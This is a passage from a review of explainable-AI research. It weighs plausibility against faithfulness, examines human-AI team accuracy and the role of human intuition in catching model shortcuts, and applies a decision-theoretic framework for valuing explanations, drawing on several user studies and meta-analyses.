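| Follows it only when she is unsure | 50% | 50% | 95% | 87.5% |

In general, let $h_k$ be her accuracy on the cases she keeps and $h_d$ her accuracy on those she hands over. If the model is equally accurate on both, then

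$$t - m = (1 - \bar{a})(h_k - m), \qquad t - h = \bar{a}\,(m - h_d)$$

A team of a person and a model is more accurate than either alone whenever the person is more accurate than the model on the cases she keeps and less accurate on the ones she hands over. To divide the cases this way, she needs to know her own strengths, not the model's.

The same problem affects a supporting result in the appendix, which states that a team cannot be more accurate than both of its members if the model shows only its answer. The paper allows acceptance to depend on how the person interprets the case, but it still assumes she has her average accuracy on every case where she rejects the model's answer. The moderator who follows the model when unsure is a counterexample, since she needs only its answer to do so.

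The assumption can also make the numbers too high. In the example with 86% accuracy, the person was right 70% of the time even on cases the model got wrong. But some cases are hard for everyone. If she is right on only half of the model's errors and on 75% of the other cases, her overall accuracy is still 70%, but the team's falls to 84%.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence for their first theorem, but it is poor support. On beer reviews, people who saw explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone, even though the explanations added nothing. A weaker conclusion still holds. If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong outputs, people who judge outputs by plausibility alone cannot tell which are right. If the team outperforms both the person and the model, the gain must then come from other information, such as the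 person's own knowledge or the model's confidence.

### The paper's data

One of the paper's two analyses of existing data tests whether plausible explanations make people agree with a model. It uses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded the tumours in 25 brain scans as high or low. They gave an initial grade, saw the model's grade with a heatmap of the regions that influenced it, then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

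The doctors' final grade matched the model's in 649 of 744 decisions. The average plausibility rating was 6.45 when they agreed with the model and 3.82 when they disagreed. After adjusting for scan difficulty, Jin, Li and Hamarneh estimate that a rating above 5 raised the probability of agreement from 77% to 94%.

Plausibility probably didn't cause all of this difference. A doctor who had already chosen the same grade as the model would probably think the heatmap matched her judgement, and she would also end up agreeing with the model. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove this link. Since the study recorded initial grades, a better test would be whether plausible heatmaps changed more minds in cases where the doctor first disagreed with the model. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Jin, Li and Hamarneh do acknowledge that agreement is a weak indicator of acceptance, because doctors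 who agree may be following their own judgement.

The other analysis tests whether selecting for plausibility produces more misleading explanations. It uses five neural networks trained to grade brain tumours, which were right about 89% of the time and differed only in their random starting values. Sixteen methods explained the networks' outputs on 74 scans, giving 370 explanations per method. Plausibility was the share of the important features that lay inside the tumour's outline. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility (from 0 to 1) was more than 0.75 higher than the probability the network gave to the correct grade.

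Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Much of this follows from the definition of a misleading explanation. Every method explained the same outputs, with the same probabilities, so only differences in plausibility could make one method's explanations cross the threshold more often than another's. The result is still evidence against the possibility that the most plausible methods look convincing only when the network is right. But nobody used these explanations to make a decision, so the analysis cannot show that they misled anyone.

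The methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh note that five methods with similar, relatively high faithfulness scores show the same tendency, but say that five are too few for a statistical test. Two of the five, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced maps that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. This casts some doubt on the faithfulness scores as well.

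Finally, the paper simulates teams of a person and a model. In line with the theorems, teams outperform both the person and the model only when plausibility is linked to correctness. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it cannot test the assumption that people are equally good at all cases, because it gives the person the same chance of being right on every case.

### Whether an explanation must be plausible to be understood

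*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by contrast, calls plausibility the most fundamental property of a valid explanation and a necessary condition for every purpose of explainable AI. This seems wrong for two of the purposes it mentions, debugging and removing bias. The explanation that pointed to snow behind the huskies was useful to developers because it exposed a bad reason for the model's prediction.

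Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue more carefully, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, meaning that its intended users can understand it. They work on educational software, where an explanation might tell a teacher why a model labeled a student as disengaged. They consider plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility because it is important to how people make sense of things. Their example of an implausible explanation, which they call nonsensical, is that a student is disengaged because she did well on a problem.

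Their framework also requires a high level of faithfulness, so it doesn't reward persuasion alone. But they write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, such as a pattern it learned from noise in its training data. Someone has to understand the explanation to draw that conclusion. A teacher who reads that a student is disengaged because the student did well can see that this makes no sense because she understands the claim.

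Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore call plausible features sufficient for understanding but not necessary. Their example is a model that tells bees from flies. If a heatmap highlights a part of the insect that people wouldn't use, they may not be able to work out what feature it refers to. Adding text that names the feature solves the problem, even though the feature is no more plausible than before. The researchers didn't test this example on people, but it suggests that explanations need to use terms people recognise, which is a weaker requirement than giving reasons they agree with.

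A further difficulty is that people can follow a model's rule without finding it plausible. Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire that asks people to predict when a model will label a student as "gaming the system", which means exploiting a tutoring program instead of learning from it. The explanation consists of grids of coloured cells, with rows labelled v01 to v24, that show the patterns the model looks for. Pinto and Paquette note that with a simple enough model, people might succeed at a task like this without understanding the features or even the subject. Such people could apply the rule without knowing why anyone would use it, and would have no view on whether the patterns are plausible. Plausibility may still be necessary for understanding why the rule is used, at least when the model's reasons are good ones.

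### Plausibility as an inexpensive first check

A more practical defence of plausibility is that people can judge it in minutes by looking at a few explanations. If a method highlights only punctuation marks, it makes sense to investigate before paying for a study with doctors or moderators.

Failing the check can show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the model or the explanation method. A developer who rejected every method that highlighted "black" in the harmless newspaper sentence would have discarded the evidence that the classifier was biased. Passing the check is even less informative, because an edge detector would also pass, even though its output doesn't depend on the model.

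Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among the properties an explanation should have, because it makes explanations easier to interpret and more likely to be accepted. Jin, Li and Hamarneh worry about this greater acceptance. But Dembinsky and colleagues also include expectations about how an explanation method should behave, such as not giving the same result for every input. This check relies on human intuition but doesn't depend on whether people agree with the model's reasons, so it avoids most of the objections.

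*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which discusses the explanations that language models give for their own answers, argues that judgements of plausibility depend on a person's expertise and background. To measure plausibility better, it recommends collecting these judgements from the people who will use the explanations, and accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective. This would make comparisons with human rationales fairer, but those rationales would still not be evidence of how the model works.

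Jin, Li and Hamarneh would still keep plausibility as an intermediate measure. Researchers would ask whether a method's explanations are more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong, rather than how plausible they are on average. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a developer is choosing between two explanation methods. The first gets a plausibility score of 0.8 on right and wrong outputs alike. The second scores 0.7 on right outputs and 0.3 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.62. The first method has the higher average, but it gives users no warning of errors. Ranking by the difference between scores on right and wrong outputs favours the second method, which does warn them. To measure this difference, the developer needs test cases with known answers. She also needs a separate test of faithfulness, because an explanation can signal that an output is wrong without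 showing how the model arrived at it.

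## When human intuition is the right standard

An explanation that looks worse when the model is wrong helps only people who know the task well enough to notice. Chacha Chen and colleagues represent the model's labels ($g$) and the true labels ($f$) as two boundaries, the model boundary and the task boundary, with the model's mistakes between them. Most explanation methods use only the model, so they show at most the model boundary. A person must already know something about the task boundary to recognise a mistake.

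The researchers call this kind of knowledge intuition. The term covers anything relevant that a person brings to the task, such as knowing that a tumour looks dark on a scan, and they note that it may be wrong. To show what happens without intuition, they imagine an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball" in an article that the model labelled as sport, the alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with that label, but not whether the connection makes sense.

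This follows from how explanations are made. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its true label, $g$ the model and $E$ an explanation computed from $g$ and $X$. Then

$$E \perp Y \mid X, g$$

Once the input and the model are fixed, the explanation adds no information about the true label. Someone who sees the model's output but knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow that output, so the person and the model together cannot beat the model alone. The proof assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can. The moderator in the previous section beat the model by deciding only the cases she was sure of, which is consistent with the proof because her confidence came from knowing the task.

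None of this conflicts with Jin, Li and Hamarneh's objection to plausibility, because intuition here is a standard for the model's decision, not for the accuracy of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues distinguish intuitions about relevance from intuitions about mechanism. For example, a judge may know that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which is an intuition about relevance. She may also have the intuition about mechanism that education makes reoffending less likely, and so distrust a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated.

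To see how much intuition affects agreement, the researchers asked 242 crowdworkers whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age and education, a simulated model's prediction, and which of the two features had influenced the prediction more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

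Seventy of the others believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. They agreed 91% of the time when the model predicted, for example, a high income for a young person with a master's degree and gave education as the reason. When it made the same prediction but gave age as the reason, they still agreed 84% of the time. When it predicted a low income for such a person, they agreed at most 25% of the time. Their agreement therefore depended far more on the prediction than on the reason given for it. The researchers had made up the profiles, so the experiment can't show whether intuition led to better decisions.

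They also suggest putting some of the missing knowledge into the explanation. If a model that detects fake hotel reviews relies on the word "Chicago", for instance, the explanation could add that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on that word. Someone has to compare the model's predictions with true labels to get that figure, so the explanation no longer comes from the model alone.

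### Why similar cases helped

Showing people similar past cases with their true labels has the same effect. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared such cases with feature attribution. Half of their 26 participants judged whether real people earned more than $50,000, this time from nine facts about each person. The other half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

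Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 with an AI's predictions, while thinking aloud. For eight of the cases, they also saw which features LIME rated as important. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers included more of the AI's mistakes than usual, so the AI was right on only 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%).

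| Task | Alone | With feature attribution | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When shown similar cases, participants did better than they or the AI did alone. They couldn't have done this just by copying the label of the most similar case, which would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

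The whole difference between the two kinds of explanation came from cases where the AI was wrong. When it was right, the published counts add up to 114 correct decisions out of 130 with either kind. When it was wrong, similar cases reduced participants' correct decisions slightly, from 38 out of 78 when they judged the same cases alone to 34, while feature attribution reduced them by about half, from 31 out of 78 to 16.

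The recordings suggest why. Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overruled the AI:

- **About the outcome.** One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **About features.** Another noticed that the AI had picked out "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not really a professor.
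- **About the AI's limits.** Some participants distrusted predictions when the AI had misjudged similar people, or when it gave a lot of weight to gender.

Feature attribution interfered with people's sense of the outcome. The highlights appeared over the biography, and one participant complained that they made people "think less". People also had to judge exact weights, which few can do. Some participants rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with the size of one bar.

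Similar cases gave a much clearer warning. The AI was wrong in 78 decisions. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants correctly overruled it 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. This warning never appeared when the AI was right. Recognising it takes little knowledge of incomes or professions, so much of the benefit probably came from the true labels rather than from participants' own intuition. Valerie Chen and colleagues mention another study in which similar cases did not help, but it showed only examples the AI had classified correctly, so participants could not see this warning.

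Participants didn't reliably know which type of explanation had helped them. Eleven preferred feature attribution and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature attribution had made better decisions with similar cases.

The study's sample and design limit how far these results apply. The researchers recruited through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company, and 73% of the participants had graduate degrees. Nearly three quarters had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts in them, but none were experts in the tasks. Each person made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation, on cases they had already seen once. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. The study is better evidence of how people use intuition than of how much seeing similar cases would help a doctor or a moderator.

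### Catching a shortcut

Intuition is most useful when a developer is checking whether a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Someone who knows about fractures has to judge that the scanner is not a symptom, because no formula can determine this. If the model relies on the scanner, its conflict with that judgment counts against the model.

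The explanation could also be at fault. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They confirmed that the models relied on the tag by adding it to other images. The models then moved more than 85% of those images to the pre-puberty category, compared with under 10% for models trained without the tag.

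Feature attributions highlighted the tag when a model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when a model ignored it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore has good reason to investigate, but should add or remove the tag and see whether the output changes before concluding that the model uses it.

An accurate explanation may not be enough to convince people that a model is faulty. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attributions closely matched the image backgrounds that a faulty model relied on, but people who saw the attributions were still unsure whether to recommend the model.

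### Checking a rule that people wrote

Sometimes people decide what counts as correct. If the law forbids using race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using it breaks the law even if it makes a model's predictions more accurate. Similarly, a platform's policy determines what counts as a correct decision by its moderators.

The standard in such cases is the rule, which may differ from what a particular reviewer finds reasonable. Participants in Valerie Chen's study distrusted predictions that gave weight to gender. They would have been right to do so if they had been auditing the model against a rule that forbade using gender. But their task was only to guess incomes, and gender may well help with that, so their distrust could have been a mistake.

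If an explanation indicates that the model used a forbidden feature, and a test on the model confirms it, the model is at fault. If a reviewer objects to a feature that the rule allows, the objection is either the reviewer's mistake or a reason to change the rule. An explanation that leaves out race doesn't show that the model ignores race. Law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted such an explanation of a model that did use race. An auditor should check whether changing only the defendant's race changes the output, and whether other features are proxies for race.

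### Justifying a decision to the person affected

A rejected loan applicant who wants to appeal needs to know the real reason for the rejection, in terms she can check against her own case. If the bank gives her a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, she will contest the wrong thing, and she may not be able to contest anything if the real reason comes as a list of numerical weights.

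Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, describe these as two kinds of accountability, one to how the system actually works and the other to the people who must "judge, justify, and act". They propose assessing explanations separately for each. An explanation has model-fit if it makes the system's procedure understandable and checkable, and world-fit if it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess.

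Their example is software that tells online shoppers whether a product review is fake. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted reviews that were long or read like advertising. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and gave its reasons in the same terms. One reason it gave was that a reviewer had described the same product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

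In an online survey, 166 people compared these written reasons with highlighted words for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting is much better) to 2 (written reasons are much better), ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Several participants called the highlighting confusing, and some suggested combining the two.

The survey shows that people strongly prefer the written reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons are better justifications. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so participants may have been expressing a single overall preference. The highlights also came from a different classifier than the written reasons.

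More seriously, ChatGPT had classified every review in the survey correctly, so the survey could not test how people respond to a persuasive explanation for a wrong classification. That test is especially important because the prompt had asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Naveed and colleagues also did not measure whether the explanations were faithful or whether they helped people make better decisions. They acknowledge both gaps and call for testing model-fit and world-fit together.

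World-fit also requires more than agreement with what people already believe. One interviewee had assumed that fake reviews are long and polished, but learned during the study that they often aren't. An explanation that repeated his assumption would have sounded right to him but left him no better at spotting fake reviews.

An explanation of a decision has failed if the person affected can't follow the reason. If she understands the reason but considers it a bad one, she is objecting to the decision, and someone should review it on its merits. Her disagreement doesn't show that the explanation is inaccurate.

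### Discovering something new

Intuition is a poor standard for a model that may have found something people don't know. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". For car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because customers tend to mention fit when something doesn't fit. "Minutes" predicted a positive review for car products, where reviewers described installing something in five minutes, but a negative one for pet products, where they described something falling apart within minutes.

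The researchers showed words like these to 300 crowdworkers and asked which kind of review each one predicted. Without help, participants were right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made them significantly more accurate. But it didn't make them significantly better at describing situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way, so they had accepted the pattern without understanding it. Participants who also saw common phrases containing the word improved at both tasks.

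In these cases, the mismatch counts against the person's intuition. However, Qu and colleagues selected only words that helped the classifier. A participant who believed every pie chart would have got every answer right, so the study can't show whether such tools also help people reject a false pattern.

That distinction can be hard to make. Chacha Chen and colleagues first cite the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews as something people rightly recognise as irrelevant, and later as something people could learn from. The fake reviews in the dataset came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels, so the word's link to fake reviews may be a quirk of the data. But people who invent a hotel stay also tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, and so may name only the city. Testing the classifier on reviews from other cities would help to separate these explanations,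 but asking more people whether the word looks relevant would not.

A real pattern can still be a bad guide to action. Qu and colleagues cite a finding that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. One plausible reason is that hospitals treat these patients sooner and more intensively. A doctor who finds the pattern absurd would therefore be right not to send asthma patients home, despite being wrong about the data.

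### Auditing for a fault nobody suspects

People can't compare an explanation with a suspicion they don't have. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. If none of the images she checks contains the tag, highlighting parts of those images can't point to it.

They tested this problem with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none:

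- SmoothGrad, a feature attribution method.
- TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the output.
- Influence functions, which rank the training examples that most affected an output.

The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
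| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV may have made people slightly more cautious about it, but a median of 3 is the middle of the scale. Small differences in this table mean little, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

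The experiment covers only images and three kinds of explanation, and others have disputed how general its conclusion is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Even so, an auditor learns very little from finding nothing strange in a set of explanations.

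Tests that don't require anyone to guess the cause are more useful. An auditor can compare a model's error rates across hospitals, scanners or groups of patients, and only then look for the cause of any differences. Averaging importance scores over thousands of inputs can also reveal features that nobody thought to check, as it did with the group names in Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech classifier. Intuition becomes useful again once a feature has been found, because someone has to decide whether the model should use it.

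### Standards for each purpose

| Purpose | Right standard | What a mismatch with intuition means |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a shortcut | Knowledge of what is relevant to the task, and a test of whether the model uses the feature | The model is at fault if the test confirms that it uses the feature. Otherwise, the explanation is. |
| Checking a rule people wrote | The rule itself | The model is at fault if it breaks the rule, however accurate it is. If the rule allows what it did, the reviewer is mistaken or the rule needs changing. |
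| Justifying a decision to the person affected | The real reason, in terms the person can understand and contest | The explanation is at fault if she can't follow it. If she follows it and objects, someone should review the decision. |
| Discovering something new | Whether the pattern holds in new data | The person may be wrong, or the model may have learned a quirk of its data. Only further testing can tell. |
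| Auditing for a fault nobody suspects | Error rates across groups and conditions, and experiments on the model | A mismatch is a reason to investigate the model and the explanation. The absence of one is not evidence that the model is sound. |

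## What an explanation is worth to someone making a decision

Many explanations have a more ordinary purpose than those in the table, which is to help someone make a decision, such as whether to delete a post. They succeed if the decisions improve. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, complained that many experiments ranking explanation methods reveal little because they define the decision too loosely. If people do no better with an explanation, it may be useless, or they may already have been doing about as well as anyone could.

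In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose a way to tell these cases apart. Before anyone runs a trial, they use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to calculate how much room for improvement a task offers.

### Describing the decision

Their framework starts by spelling out the decision:

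- **State** ($s$): the fact that matters but that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a post violates the rules.
- **Action** ($a$): what she can do, here delete the post or keep it.
- **Payoff** ($u(a, s)$): how good each action is in each state. If a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average payoff is simply accuracy.
- **Signal** ($v$): what she sees before she chooses, such as the post, the classifier's label and an explanation.

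The researcher also needs to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, and estimates this from cases with known answers.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all these frequencies. When she sees a signal, she uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state is, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average payoff is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big]$$

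Nobody who sees only the same signal can do better on average. Without any signal, she has to take the same action every time, and the best she can get is

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

The value of the information in the signal is the difference, $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

Suppose 30% of posts violate a platform's rules. Someone who knows only this figure should keep every post, and will be right 70% of the time. If the ideal decision-maker is right 95% of the time when she can read the posts, reading them is worth 25 percentage points of accuracy. She gets the remaining 5% wrong because she can't distinguish them from posts with the opposite answer.

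These numbers depend on the payoff. If missing a violation were four times as bad as deleting a harmless post, the average loss per post would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units from keeping everything and 0.7 from deleting everything. Without a signal, the ideal decision-maker would then delete everything. After reading a post, she would delete it if the chance of a violation was above 20%.

### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation

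Let $x$ be the post, $\hat{y}$ the classifier's label and $z$ an explanation that depends only on these two, so that $z = E(x, \hat{y})$ for some function $E$. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has the post and the label. They use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, but the argument needs only three steps:

1. The explanation can't make her worse off, because she is free to ignore it. So $R_{x,\hat{y},z} \ge R_{x,\hat{y}}$.
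2. Take the best possible rule for deciding from the post, the label and the explanation. Someone with only the post and the label can work out $E(x, \hat{y})$ herself and apply the same rule, so she makes the same decision on every post. So $R_{x,\hat{y}} \ge R_{x,\hat{y},z}$.
3. Both can hold only if the two payoffs are equal:

$$R_{x,\hat{y},z} = R_{x,\hat{y}}$$

Some methods, such as LIME, also use random sampling. This makes no difference as long as the randomness is unrelated to whether the post violates the rules.

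By the same reasoning, the classifier's label is no use to an ideal moderator who has read the post, because the classifier derives the label from the post. But the proof covers only ideal moderators, and a classifier can still help real ones.

Similar past cases with their true labels don't help her either, because she already knows how often posts of each kind violate the rules.

The proof holds only if the decision-maker sees everything the model uses. Suppose the classifier also uses an account's history, which the moderator's screen doesn't show. An explanation showing that the account has posted the same text 400 times today would give even an ideal moderator new information.

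### What this implies about real people

When people can see all the information the model uses, an explanation can help them only by making up for a shortcoming in how they use that information. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Hullman describes this as "unlocking" information that was already in front of them.

Guo and colleagues sketch how this could work for several kinds of imperfect decision-maker. Some take in the input imperfectly. A moderator who skims a long post may miss a slur in its last line, and a highlight would draw her attention to it. Others have the right information but choose inconsistently. An explanation may help them judge whether the model is right in a particular case, for example by letting them compare the highlighted words with their own idea of what breaks the rules. As earlier sections showed, this comparison can also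 mislead them.

Someone who doesn't know the task can't make this comparison and needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the label is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such measures of uncertainty as explainable AI.

### The three values

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. Let $X$ stand for the input, such as the post, $A^H$ for the decisions people make without the explanation, and $B$ for people's actual average payoff:

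$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$$\text{human-complementary value} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

$$\text{behavioural value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that moderators in the example above already make the right decision on 90% of posts, and that a trial then randomly gives some of them explanations:

| Value | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal decision-maker with the posts and with no signal | 95% − 70% = 25 points |
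| Human-complementary | The ideal decision-maker with the posts and with only the moderators' verdicts | 95% − 90% = 5 points |
| Behavioural | Real moderators with and without explanations | 92% − 90% = 2 points, if the trial finds 92% |

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. If it is small, even perfect use of the information in each case hardly improves decisions, which makes the task a poor choice for testing explanations.

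The human-complementary value is the part that people haven't already captured. To calculate it, the researcher works out how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she saw the moderators' verdicts but not the posts. She would follow verdicts that were 90% accurate, but in other tasks she might correct them. For instance, if most of the moderators' deletions were wrong, she would keep the posts they deleted.

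The behavioural value is the effect that an ordinary trial measures, and the other two values show how large that effect is relative to the possible gain. In the example, the moderators gained 2 of a possible 5 points, or 40%. If they had started at 75%, the same 2 points would be only 10% of the possible gain.

The behavioural value can be negative if explanations mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretic value. If moderators were right 60% of the time without explanations and 88% with them, they would gain 28 points on a task where the theoretic value is only 25. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling the moderators that 70% of posts are harmless could have been enough to raise their accuracy to 70%.

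A researcher can also measure how much information an explanation contains by itself. Suppose the ideal decision-maker sees only the highlighted words and is right 80% of the time. The highlights then account for 10 of the 25 points, and the other 15 require the rest of the post. Guo and colleagues caution that the method whose explanations contain the most information by themselves may not help people most.

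Hullman recommends that developers check the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and run a trial only if both are large enough. The second check requires people's decisions on a sample of cases, but no explanations.

The 95% ceiling has to be estimated from data, which is difficult for text and images. Hardly any two posts are identical, so someone who had memorised the data would appear to be right every time. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar inputs into clusters and accept a grouping only if the ideal decision-maker does about as well on data held back for checking. Clustering discards detail, so people who read the full posts could beat the estimated ceiling. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues say that participants in a trial should see the clustered version instead of the full posts.

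### Two published experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from two earlier experiments. Participants in both had read full reviews, not clusters, so the ceilings are estimates rather than strict limits.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Compared with no explanation, accuracy was 10 points higher (with an interval from 7 to 13) for participants who saw highlights on the words that mattered to the classifier, 8 points higher (4 to 11) for those who saw two similar reviews, and 7 points higher (3 to 10) for those who saw words highlighted at random.

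The result for random highlighting makes the other two harder to interpret. Highlighting randomly chosen words produced most of the improvement, even though it gave no clue to what the classifier relied on. This is probably because any highlighting made people follow the classifier more often, and the classifier in this study was far more accurate than unaided people. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't prove that the content of an explanation helped.

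In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The behavioural values ranged from −2 to +1 points. When Guo and colleagues added the explanations to people's own decisions, the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing, except from one kind of explanation for the book reviews. They conclude that anyone who had applied the framework before the study would have predicted the disappointing result.

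That conclusion goes too far. By the paper's own account, an explanation can help people without containing new information, by making them notice what is in the review, so these explanations could still help even though they added little information of their own. To predict failure, the researchers would also have to show that people had little left to gain from the reviews, or that the explanations were unlikely to help them gain it.

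### Demonstrations without people

The paper's medical example uses hospital records and chest X-rays. The decision-maker chooses whether to perform a biopsy on a patient who may have a heart problem, and blood tests supply the correct answer. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker gets with no signal. Examples of similar patients contained more information of their own than LIME or SHAP scores did, but all three contained far less than the full records.

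The researchers derived these decisions by applying a rule to findings in the radiologists' written reports, so no doctor actually made them. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the derived decisions captured almost none of the available value. This is probably due more to the rule than to the radiologists, who had not written their reports to recommend biopsies. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not how much doctors would gain from explanations.

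The other demonstration comes from interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that this field, too, should judge its methods by the decisions they improve. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to read a prompt and the text one of the models had produced, and decide whether the text came from the toxic model.

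The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern. Each explanation described one to five of the most important features. The ideal decision-maker benefited from each of the first three features, but hardly at all from the fourth and fifth. With three features, the descriptions alone contained nearly everything needed for the decision.

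A language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions instead of people. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. Guo and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as information that the decision-maker failed to use, and suggest training as a remedy. But people might fail on different cases than Qwen did, or not at all. Qwen had also written the feature descriptions, which may have made them easier for it to use.

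### The average effect across studies

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have looked at whether explanations improve decisions. They report effects as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23), so they did not achieve complementary performance.

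Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. But the rows of this table come largely from different experiments, with different tasks and models. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for instance, the comparison would hide a benefit.

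*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing people who saw an AI's output and an explanation with people in the same study who saw only the output. The analysis covers classification tasks in 33 studies, with 7,706 participants in this comparison. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about 0.9 points.

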